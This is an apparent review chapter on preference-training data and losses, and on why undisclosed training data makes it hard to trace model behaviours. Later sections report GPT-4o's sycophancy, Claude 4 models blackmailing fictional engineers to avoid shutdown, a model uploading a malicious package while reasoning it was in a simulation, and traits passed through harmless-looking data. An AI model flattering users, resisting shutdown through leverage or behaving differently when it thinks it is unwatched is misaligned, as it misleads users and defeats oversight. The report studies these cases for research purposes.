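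Scores vary across the five original datasets by 3.8 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. The final version of UltraMix, which combines parts of all five, beats the best of them by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen, with 30% fewer pairs.

The researchers built their mixture in three steps. First, they filtered the pairs and removed duplicates. A language model graded every prompt, and they kept pairs with good prompts whose chosen answer got a higher reward-model score than the rejected one and was not among the lowest-scoring chosen answers in its dataset. This first version did only slightly better than the Tülu 3 mixture, and it was worse at coding and at following precise instructions. They decided that their filters had removed too many useful examples, so they added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code in the second step and 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning in the third.

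The last 3,000 pairs make up less than 2% of the final mixture but raised the averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points. On Llama, they added 1.6 points on GSM8K, though they were not chosen for mathematics. They may have helped the model follow instructions more generally, as the researchers believe. But the researchers revised the mixture after seeing its results on the same 14 benchmarks they used for the final scores, so some of the gain may come from fitting those benchmarks.

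UltraMix beat the Tülu 3 mixture on each of six other models, by 1.1 to 1.9 points, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole gain. These leads are smaller than on the two models used to develop UltraMix, which would fit a modest amount of overfitting, though most of the six are also smaller models. The Tülu 3 mixture was the best of the original five datasets on all eight models, but it was also the largest, so its success may partly reflect its size.

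### Better chosen answers or a wider gap

If the choice of dataset matters, the next question is which property of the pairs makes the difference. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

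where $\pi_w$ gives the probability of each answer among the chosen answers and $\pi_l$ its probability among the rejected ones. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves $\pi_w$. The trained model then writes answers just like the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues therefore think it unreasonable to expect answers much better than those.

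Researchers used Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model to compare the effects of changing the chosen and rejected answers in preference data. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took five answers and ranked them with a reward model. With the worst answer always rejected, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected answer while keeping the best answer as the chosen one had less effect, with scores ranging from 33.6 to 36.5.

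The first of these comparisons also widens the gap between the two answers, so they built datasets to separate the two effects. These are three of them:

| Dataset | Average reward of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Worse chosen answers, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Better chosen answers, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |

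Improving the chosen answers added 8.7 points while the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed almost the same. Widening the gap with the same chosen answers added 1.4 points. Quality changed more than the gap did, but its effect was still larger per unit of reward, at about 4.0 points against 0.9. A second set of datasets gave 7.1 points for quality and 0.8 for the gap.

The quality of the chosen answers may matter less than the AlpacaEval 2 results indicate, because the benchmark's judge and the reward model could both score the same styles highly. On GSM8K, the same improvement in chosen answers added only 0.7 points. The gap between chosen and rejected answers may also matter more than Pan and colleagues suggest. They report no steady trend as the rejected answers change, but on UltraFeedback three of their five benchmark scores rose at every step as the rejected answer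 got worse.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is as good as what it already writes. They first demonstrated this with bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After they trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they trained it only to imitate the answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing.

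A more realistic experiment used UltraFeedback after removing all answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, the researchers paired the 8B model's own answers with the 3B model's. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average to 64.3, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gains were small, but the direction of the preference mattered.

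Geng and colleagues based their largest experiment on the Tülu 3 recipe, in which models with up to about 72 billion parameters answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o judges the answers at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the SFT model but used no judge, taking every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks, even though Qwen 2.5 3B was no stronger than the SFT model being trained on its answers.

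### Whether both can be right

The two views are easier to reconcile than they appear. Pan and colleagues' formula allows a model to go beyond its chosen answers, because their example with $\beta = 1$ is a special case. Suppose an answer is 10% more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies its weight by 1.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies it by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. A small but consistent difference between the two sets can therefore have a large effect when $\beta$ is low.

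Even so, the formula can't fully explain the 81 headings. According to Pan and colleagues' theory, DPO can't make an answer more likely if nothing like it appears in the data, and none of the training answers had more than three headings. But the theory treats each answer separately, and a neural network that learns to prefer three headings to two may generalise and prefer more headings everywhere.

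The quality of the chosen answers relative to the model in training seems to explain most of the disagreement. Both papers compared DPO with simply imitating the chosen answers. These are their AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Chosen answers | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five (Pan and colleagues) | 12.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| From weaker models (Geng and colleagues) | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 |

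Imitating the chosen answers was enough to produce nearly the whole gain when those answers were much better than the model's own, so their quality mattered most. When they were worse, imitation did serious damage, and only the comparison with the rejected answers could help. The starting models differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a contrast.

Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters up to a point. The chosen answers must not be much worse than the model's own, but above that threshold the result depends mostly on the size of the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Pan and colleagues agree that some gap is necessary but found that widening it further adds little. The two teams therefore disagree about whether a wider gap helps once the chosen answers are good enough. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, because Pan and colleagues relied mainly on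 a chat benchmark and Geng and colleagues on an average over many skills. Training on both teams' pairs and testing on the same benchmarks would show how much.

An experiment by Ivison and colleagues seems to support the importance of the gap between chosen and rejected answers, but it is hard to interpret. They divided the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers into strong, middle and weak groups and made a 10,000-prompt dataset from each group's answers. Models trained on these datasets scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, so stronger answers brought no benefit. However, GPT-4 had given the strong models similar average ratings, from 4.1 to 4.5, while the weak models' averages ranged from 2.6 to 3.4. The strong group therefore probably had better chosen answers but smaller gaps, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

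Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs don't show which theory is right either, because they combine good chosen answers with a very wide quality gap, and both theories predict that such pairs will work well. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. On-policy data may also help. Pan and colleagues found that making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

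### Why the ranges are hard to compare

It is tempting to compare the range of scores across losses with the range across datasets and conclude that the larger one matters more.

| Experiment | What varied | Measure | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | 20 losses | GSM8K | 15.7 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B | 8 losses | Arena-Hard | 8.0 |
| Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 2 13B | 14 datasets | Average of six skills | 9.5 |
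| *When Data is the Algorithm*, Llama 8B | 5 datasets | Average of 14 benchmarks | 3.8 |
| *When Data is the Algorithm*, Qwen 7B | 5 datasets | Average of 14 benchmarks | 2.5 |

Losses seem to matter more by this measure, which is the opposite of what Li concluded. But one or two bad options can produce much of a range. Leaving out SimPO and AlphaPO cuts Li's range from 15.7 points to 8.1. Averaging over many benchmarks can also hide large changes on a few. On Llama, the five datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm* are 3.8 points apart on average across benchmarks, but 5.6 points apart on GSM8K alone.

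The losses are also more alike than the datasets. Most of the losses are small changes to DPO, while the datasets range from programming exercises to votes on Reddit posts. If researchers had compared 14 slightly different versions of UltraFeedback, data might have looked unimportant. The gap between the best and worst scores also tends to grow with the number of options. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 14 will be about three times as far apart on average as two picked at random.

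Experiments that vary both factors on the same models avoid some of these problems. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison of DPO and PPO, the range across five datasets was nine times the average difference between the methods. Comparing five datasets but only two methods would account for about a factor of two in that ratio. Data therefore mattered more than method for those two methods and a deliberately varied set of datasets. The SimPO results were less one-sided, since the gap between the best and worst of the nine losses was larger than the gap between results from the two sets of labels.

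All of these experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and most of their training data were labelled by models or built from a single benchmark. Frontier developers train far larger models and have private human comparisons that outsiders can't test. Extrapolating across model sizes is risky, since in Li's experiments supervised fine-tuning beat DPO by 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters but lost to it by 7 at 7 billion.

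## When a model's behaviour traces back to undisclosed data

Alignment researchers often care more about particular behaviours, such as flattering users or helping with dangerous requests, than about a model's average benchmark score. Any stage of training, including preference training, can cause these behaviours. Finding the cause usually requires access to the training data, which only the developer has for most frontier models.

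### Safety after training on Chatbot Arena votes

Ivison and colleagues found a large drop in safety after training on Chatbot Arena votes, and anyone can investigate it because the votes are public. Their safety score combines two benchmarks. ToxiGen tests whether a model produces hateful text about groups of people. XSTest tests whether it refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

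With DPO, the 2024 votes cut the SFT model's score from 91.8 to 58.1, and a smaller set from 2023 cut it to 67.3. PPO on the 2023 votes lowered it only to 79.4, so the change of method avoided about half of the damage. These are the safety scores for all five datasets on which Ivison and colleagues tried both methods:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
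| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |

PPO leads by 2.3 points on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from the Arena votes. This may be because DPO makes the Arena answers more likely, including any toxic ones that voters preferred, while PPO trains only on answers the model writes itself. Both this explanation and the researchers' suggestion that Arena volunteers prefer toxic answers are guesses, but an outsider could test them by reading the pairs, removing the toxic ones and training again.

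The same votes also raised the model's instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 with the 2024 data. A team that tested only chat skills would have seen an improvement.

### Sycophancy in Anthropic's public comparisons

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert blames it on preference data that reward supportive, confident answers more than accurate ones. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. They had GPT-4 describe the answers in 15,000 pairs by 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer the labeller had chosen.

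The model correctly predicted about 71% of the labellers' choices it had not seen, and agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which answer they preferred. Labellers also favoured truthful answers, so the data rewarded both honesty and flattery, which conflict whenever the user is wrong.

Most of these researchers worked at Anthropic, but an outsider could repeat this part of the study because it needed only the public file and access to GPT-4. They needed inside access to test the private reward model behind Claude 2, which sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. They also found sycophancy in models before reinforcement learning began, so preference data can't be the only cause.

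Outsiders have studied the same comparisons for other purposes. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 of the texts by hand according to the human value they expressed, then trained a classifier to sort the rest. In that sample, 37% were about seeking information, 31% were about wisdom or knowledge, and only 3% were about justice and rights.

These figures are weak evidence of what a model would learn from the data, because Obi and colleagues pooled the chosen and rejected answers. If a user asks for a recipe, both answers count as information seeking, whichever one the labeller preferred. Comparing the values in the chosen answer with those in the rejected one would be more informative, and the public file also allows this.

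### What the Olmo team found in its own data

Olmo 3 sometimes introduced itself as another company's model. Geng and Lambert don't explain why in their slides, but other companies' models wrote many of its training answers, and some of those answers probably included the name of the model that wrote them. Because the Allen Institute released the preference pairs, anyone can search them for phrases like "I am Qwen".

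The effect of length bias on hallucination (invented facts) was harder to notice. The model did better on tests, but the team thought it hallucinated more in use. The slides include no numbers or mechanism, but a longer answer has more room for invented details, and a test that checks only one fact would miss them.

Length bias is easy to find in public preference pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that in unfiltered preference data the chosen answers are often longer than the rejected ones, and that controlling for length in DPO made the model's answers shorter. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes length as a trivial shortcut in pairs written by Qwen and Gemma models, but not in those written by Olmo 2 models. In the Olmo 2 pairs it examined for style, a simple classifier could still separate chosen from rejected answers by formatting, such as bold text and hash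 marks. A model trained on such pairs can lower its loss by copying one writer's formatting without getting better at the task.

Releasing intermediate models also helps, because outsiders can then test a model after each stage of training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examines a bias towards harmless options that appears even when a model is continuing plain text or the user's side of a conversation. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at the DPO stage. In Olmo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model that went through the same stages, the bias hardly changed.

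The preference data probably explain the difference. The Instruct model learned from pairs of chat answers, and the Think model from pairs that contrasted strong and weak reasoning. The two models differ in other ways too, so a firmer test would be to swap their preference data and repeat the DPO stage, which outsiders with enough computing power could do.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Lambert cites a user who told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet. It replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

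OpenAI explained in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed on 2 May, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

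Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user feedback scores them at 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The honest answer earns the higher reward when user feedback makes up 30% of the reward, but not when it makes up 40%. Finding out whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem would therefore require the reward weights as well as the ratings, and OpenAI published neither.

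Outsiders also couldn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The update included memory changes and fresher data, and OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own. If so, the harm came from an interaction, which OpenAI could have measured by removing one change at a time. Its account includes no such experiment, and OpenAI called the explanation an "early assessment". Lambert tells students more definitely that the feedback signal overpowered the primary rewards. This may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

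OpenAI's checks had not stopped the release. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had good reason to measure it, because the study of Anthropic's public comparisons had already shown that people's preferences can reward agreement.

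### Causes that developers traced in 2026

OpenAI traced a stranger habit in more detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company found the cause:

- It checked ChatGPT's traffic and found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. By that count, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.
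- It compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the outputs that contained them.
- It tracked the habit during training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy setting as with it.
- It searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many more examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

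Users could notice the goblins, and a careful user might have connected them with the Nerdy setting. The rest of the investigation required access to OpenAI's private traffic, rewards and training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding product.

Sometimes the cause is something the data leave out. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover the situation, and they mostly blame the latter. Nearly all the harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests had the model use tools on its own. They think that without relevant training, the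 model fell back on what it had learned from the web, including science fiction about hostile AI.

Their experiments support this explanation. Training on either better safety data or stories about well-behaved AI reduced the bad behaviour. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness didn't undo the improvement, which makes it less likely that this training had been rewarding blackmail. An outsider might have found nothing wrong with any single preference pair in Claude 4's data, and would have needed the whole collection to see that it contained almost no tool use.

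Even complete access to a model's training data doesn't guarantee that its developer can explain a behaviour. In a 2026 cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of this biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause.

A likely contributor to the biased reasoning was the lack of training environments designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with a few of these environments and one without. It released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model (lower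 is better). These environments are not preference data, but only someone able to change the training data and retrain the model could have run the experiment.

### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Reading the data can also fail to explain a model's behaviour because some traits pass between models through seemingly unrelated text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. After they trained a copy of the original model on these lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

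Harmful traits spread in the same way. When a model trained to misbehave wrote the numbers, the student model trained on them sometimes gave violent or antisocial answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither people nor language models could reliably detect the trait by inspecting the data.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points, for example when GPT-4.1 nano wrote the numbers and a Qwen model learned from them. This makes it a smaller concern for Olmo 3, whose chosen answers came from Qwen, and a larger one for on-policy data. The researchers mainly tested imitation rather than preference training, so it's less clear how strongly traits would pass through preference pairs. An outsider would need to know which model wrote each answer to judge the risk, since the text alone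 might look harmless.

### Inconsistent labellers

A finished dataset also does not show how much its labels depend on who gave them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which the same person rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, one labeller scored an exchange of "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one labeller gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request reworded.

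When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers from PluriHarms, the majority judgement on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests, and average harm ratings rose. They write in their abstract that filtering shifts the average by over 13 points, but in the experiment 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the labellers. If both halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about half that gap.

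The new majority isn't necessarily more accurate. A labeller who calls almost everything very harmful will look consistent, because their ratings have little room to vary. Filtering could therefore remove people with more permissive views as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The ratings are also of single items rather than preference pairs.

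A developer's choice of which labellers to keep could plausibly change which requests its model refuses. Outsiders can't test this with most public preference datasets, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. With private data, they usually don't know whether the developer filtered its labellers.

### Comparing a model with its labelling instructions

Closed data also prevent a basic check of whether a model behaves as its labellers were supposed to teach it. The check needs the labelling instructions, the labels and the model. Suppose the instructions tell labellers to prefer lock-picking help to a refusal unless the user seems to be planning a burglary. A researcher could count how often the labels follow that rule, then ask the model similar questions and count how often its answers do. The percentages here are invented:

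| Labels that follow the rule | Model's answers that follow it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Labelling and training both worked |
| 60% | 60% | Labellers misunderstood or ignored the rule |
| 95% | 60% | The reward model, the loss or other training data interfered |
| 60% | 95% | Other training made up for poor labels |

Someone with only the instructions and the model can't tell the second row from the third. The developer would need to retrain its labellers in one case and change how it trains the model in the other.

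For the best-documented models from frontier developers, one of the three items is always missing. OpenAI withheld the InstructGPT comparisons, and Anthropic withheld its 2022 model. People could compare GPT-4o's flattery with the Model Spec, which discouraged it, but they had no labels or ratings to show where the model's behaviour had diverged from the spec.

Vague instructions, like those for Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, would weaken the check even if everything were public. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If a user shares a bad business plan, criticism and encouragement could both follow the instructions, and only the labels would show which one the developer rewarded.

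### Testing behaviour without the data

A developer could reply that outsiders don't need the data because they can test the model directly, and this is often true. Researchers can measure a model with XSTest without the Chatbot Arena votes, and ChatGPT's users noticed its sycophancy without seeing the ratings. Tests also measure the combined effect of every training stage, which is hard to predict from the data. For example, Geng and Lambert report that one SFT model did worse than another before DPO but far better after both had gone through it.

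But tests find only what someone thinks to look for. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5 faced roughly that situation. Anthropic has since added such a test, but it can't fully recreate the incident because the test is a simulation, so a model that concludes it is in one will be right, unlike in the incident.

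A good test result can also be misleading if the developer trained on similar questions. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Their best version lowered the rate of bad behaviour on the tests from 22% to about 3%, and a larger dataset lowered it to about 1%. Yet they concluded that this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

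Training on advice about difficult ethical choices achieved the same improvement on the tests with about 3 million tokens of data, compared with 85 million for the other approach, and the resulting model did best on a broader assessment. An outsider who saw only the blackmail scores could not have told the two approaches apart. If they had known what was in the training data, they could have judged which result to trust less and which other situations to test.

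## What disclosure would make attribution possible, and what it would cost

Researchers could answer some questions about loss functions and data without any disclosure from companies, because the missing experiments need only public datasets and computing time. Answering the others depends on what developers describe, release or show to outside reviewers, or on what the law requires them to publish.

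### A minimal experiment

A researcher proposing a new loss could compare it with DPO on three preference datasets with different origins, such as UltraFeedback, a human-labelled dataset and response pairs generated by the model being trained. A researcher proposing new data could compare it with an established dataset under three losses. DPO, IPO and KTO would be a good choice because better labels helped IPO far more than KTO in the SimPO experiments.

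Either design has six combinations of loss and data. With $L$ losses, $D$ datasets, $H$ tuning attempts per combination and $S$ final runs with different random seeds, the number of training runs is

$$N = L \times D \times (H + S)$$

Eight tuning attempts plus three seeds make 11 runs, and six sets of these make 66. At one GPU-hour per run and $3 an hour, as in Li's experiments on small models, this costs about $200. At 16 GPU-hours per run, which Meng and colleagues needed for their Gemma 2 model, it costs about $3,200, plus the fees for any model that judges the answers. A second starting model would double both figures. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher should tune on different questions from those used for the final scores.

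Three seeds are enough for some purposes but not others. The standard errors below are for scores that vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The two values of $\sigma$ are the ones Li measured for DPO after and before fixing the fault in the order of the training examples.

| Quantity | Standard error | If σ = 0.6 | If σ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the loss, averaged over three datasets | 0.47σ | 0.3 | 1.1 |
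| Effect of the loss on one dataset | 0.82σ | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Difference in that effect between two datasets | 1.15σ | 0.7 | 2.7 |

An effect must be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation. Even with the smaller $\sigma$, this design would miss an interaction of 1.1 points, like the one in the SimPO example. Halving the standard errors takes four times as many seeds.

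*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to prefer answers that reflect traditional or secular values, and answers that stress security or self-expression. It compared instructions in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. With ordinary sampling, all four methods worked poorly, even when the candidate answers came from the 21 models behind the PRISM dataset. All four worked much better when a single model wrote four deliberately different answers at once. Since this held for every method, a weakness in one loss can't explain it.

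A design like this doesn't require any company to reveal a secret, but it can't show anything about private data. Authors can also bias the results by trying ten datasets and reporting only the three that favour their loss. Conferences could reduce this by naming the datasets in advance, or authors could register their choice before training, as Chaudhry did with predictions.

### Describing the data without releasing them

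The best-known format for describing a dataset is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It asks why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and labelled it, and who maintains it. Hutchinson and colleagues propose that teams write requirements, a design, a diary of how they carried it out, a test report and a maintenance plan as they work. The diary would be especially useful for attribution because it records what went wrong and why the team changed course. Datasheets written after the work tend to omit this information.

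*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists what companies should disclose about their use of RLHF to the public or to auditors. The list is meant to reveal risks, so it leaves out some details that matter for attribution.

| Detail | In the 2023 list? | How it helps explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer selected and trained labellers | Yes | A change of labellers could be the cause |
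| How it chose the examples to label | Yes | The skills that improved may match the new prompts |
| Type of feedback, such as comparisons or ratings | Yes | Determines which losses the data can support |
| Quality checks and agreement between labellers | Yes | Indicates how noisy the labels are |
| Reward model's loss and its treatment of disagreement | Yes | Separates a change of method from a change of data |
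| Which models wrote the answers, and with what instructions | Not explicitly | Shows whether the data were on-policy |
| Rules for pairing and filtering | Not explicitly | Affects the gap between chosen and rejected answers |
| Number of pairs | Not explicitly | More data could be the cause |

A datasheet could describe the labellers, prompts and filters in detail and still omit the instructions given to the answering models, which can change what preferences the data captures. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, labellers can't choose it, and the preference for it can't be learned from the data, whatever the loss function. With ordinary sampling, only 15% of four-answer sets contained at least one answer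 with traditional values. Asking the model for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

Descriptions of a dataset don't provide the scores needed to divide a gain between method and data, but they can make some explanations more likely. Suppose a new model is much better at programming, and its datasheet shows that the share of prompts about code rose from 5% to 30% while the loss stayed the same. The data are then the likely cause, although another stage of training could be responsible. A detailed description also lets outsiders build a similar dataset and test it.

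Most of the reasons for secrecy don't apply to these documents, and a developer worried about competitors could publish details of its newest prompts and instructions a year or two later. Writing the documents should take little work if the team keeps notes. Reconstructing two-year-old filtering rules after the people who wrote them had left would be much harder.

### Whether anyone fills in or reads the documents

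People document datasets well mainly when others use them. In 2024 Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. This doesn't show that good documentation attracts users, since creators may improve a description once a dataset becomes popular.

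Companies disclose more when asked, but voluntary disclosure is easy to reverse. For the 2024 Transparency Index, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, according to Wan and colleagues. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used to train its main model in 2024 but not in 2025, despite being one of the most open companies in the Index.

Readers don't always act on disclosures, either. The Zephyr team published a TruthfulQA score even though the UltraFeedback paper had listed that benchmark as one of the dataset's sources.

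Vague documents are a more serious problem. A document could technically answer two of the items in the 2023 list by saying "We used trained labellers and careful quality control". A more useful entry (with invented numbers) would be "412 labellers passed a 30-question test, two people judged 10% of the pairs, and they agreed on 71% of those". Asking for numbers and original documents, such as the labelling instructions, makes it harder to give empty answers.

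### What each kind of release lets an outsider repeat

When a developer releases a dataset, anyone can train on it with a different loss and publish scores that the developer never did. Four recent releases differ in how much else an outsider could repeat.

| Release | Who or what judged the answers | What an outsider can repeat | What is hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (Nvidia) | People | Training, including with losses that use strength of preference | The human labelling |
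| Community Alignment (Meta) | 3,603 people in five countries | Training, generating varied answers, and giving new labellers the same instructions | The original judgements |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute) | Mostly GPT-4o | Training from the published SFT model | The labelling, if OpenAI withdraws that version of GPT-4o; the first stage of training, which Meta did |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | Mostly a rule that the larger Qwen model's answer wins | Every stage, including making new pairs | The first stage of training, because of its cost |

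HelpSteer3 contains more than 40,000 comparisons on general questions, science, code and languages other than English. Labellers rated how strongly they preferred one answer over the other, on a scale from −3 to 3. These ratings let outsiders test Llama 2's margin loss. Nvidia had already used similar ratings from HelpSteer2 to compare the ordinary reward-model loss with two variants, one that adds a margin and one that gives strong preferences more weight.

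Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset with their method for producing varied answers. It has 233,319 comparisons, about 65 per labeller, and 44% of the judgements include a written explanation. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of more than 2,500 prompts. A researcher could therefore remove inconsistent labellers, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes, which few preference datasets allow. Meta presents the dataset as a resource for research, not as the data behind a particular product, so it doesn't explain why any Llama model behaves as it does.

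The two human datasets come from large companies, probably because of the cost. At the illustrative price of $5 per comparison, HelpSteer3 would cost about $200,000 and Community Alignment about $1.2 million. Most of the objections to release are weaker for data collected with publication in mind, because the developer can get labellers' consent, negotiate the vendor's contract and avoid dangerous topics from the start.

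As a compromise, a developer could publish a random sample of an existing private dataset. A thousand pairs would be enough to estimate how often the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, to within about 3 percentage points. Checking them for personal information would take about 83 hours at five minutes each, and a competitor would gain little from training on so few. But a sample that small would probably miss rare faults. If one pair in 10,000 rewarded a strange habit, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including such a pair. Readers would also have to trust that the developer had drawn the sample at random.

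### From open models to frontier models

Open-recipe projects can answer attribution questions thoroughly for their own models, but it's unclear how far those answers apply to frontier models, which are usually larger, start from different training and go through much more reinforcement learning. Li's ranking of losses changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, although part of the change came from how Li scored the models' answers. When the Allen Institute applied the Tülu 3 recipe to a 405-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores more than it had at smaller sizes.

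The findings from open projects most likely to carry over to models like Claude or Gemini are large effects that appear at several model sizes and with different starting models, while an exact ranking of similar losses is unlikely to. Open projects are also more useful for showing that something can happen, such as length bias distorting progress on hallucination, than for estimating how large the effect is in those models.

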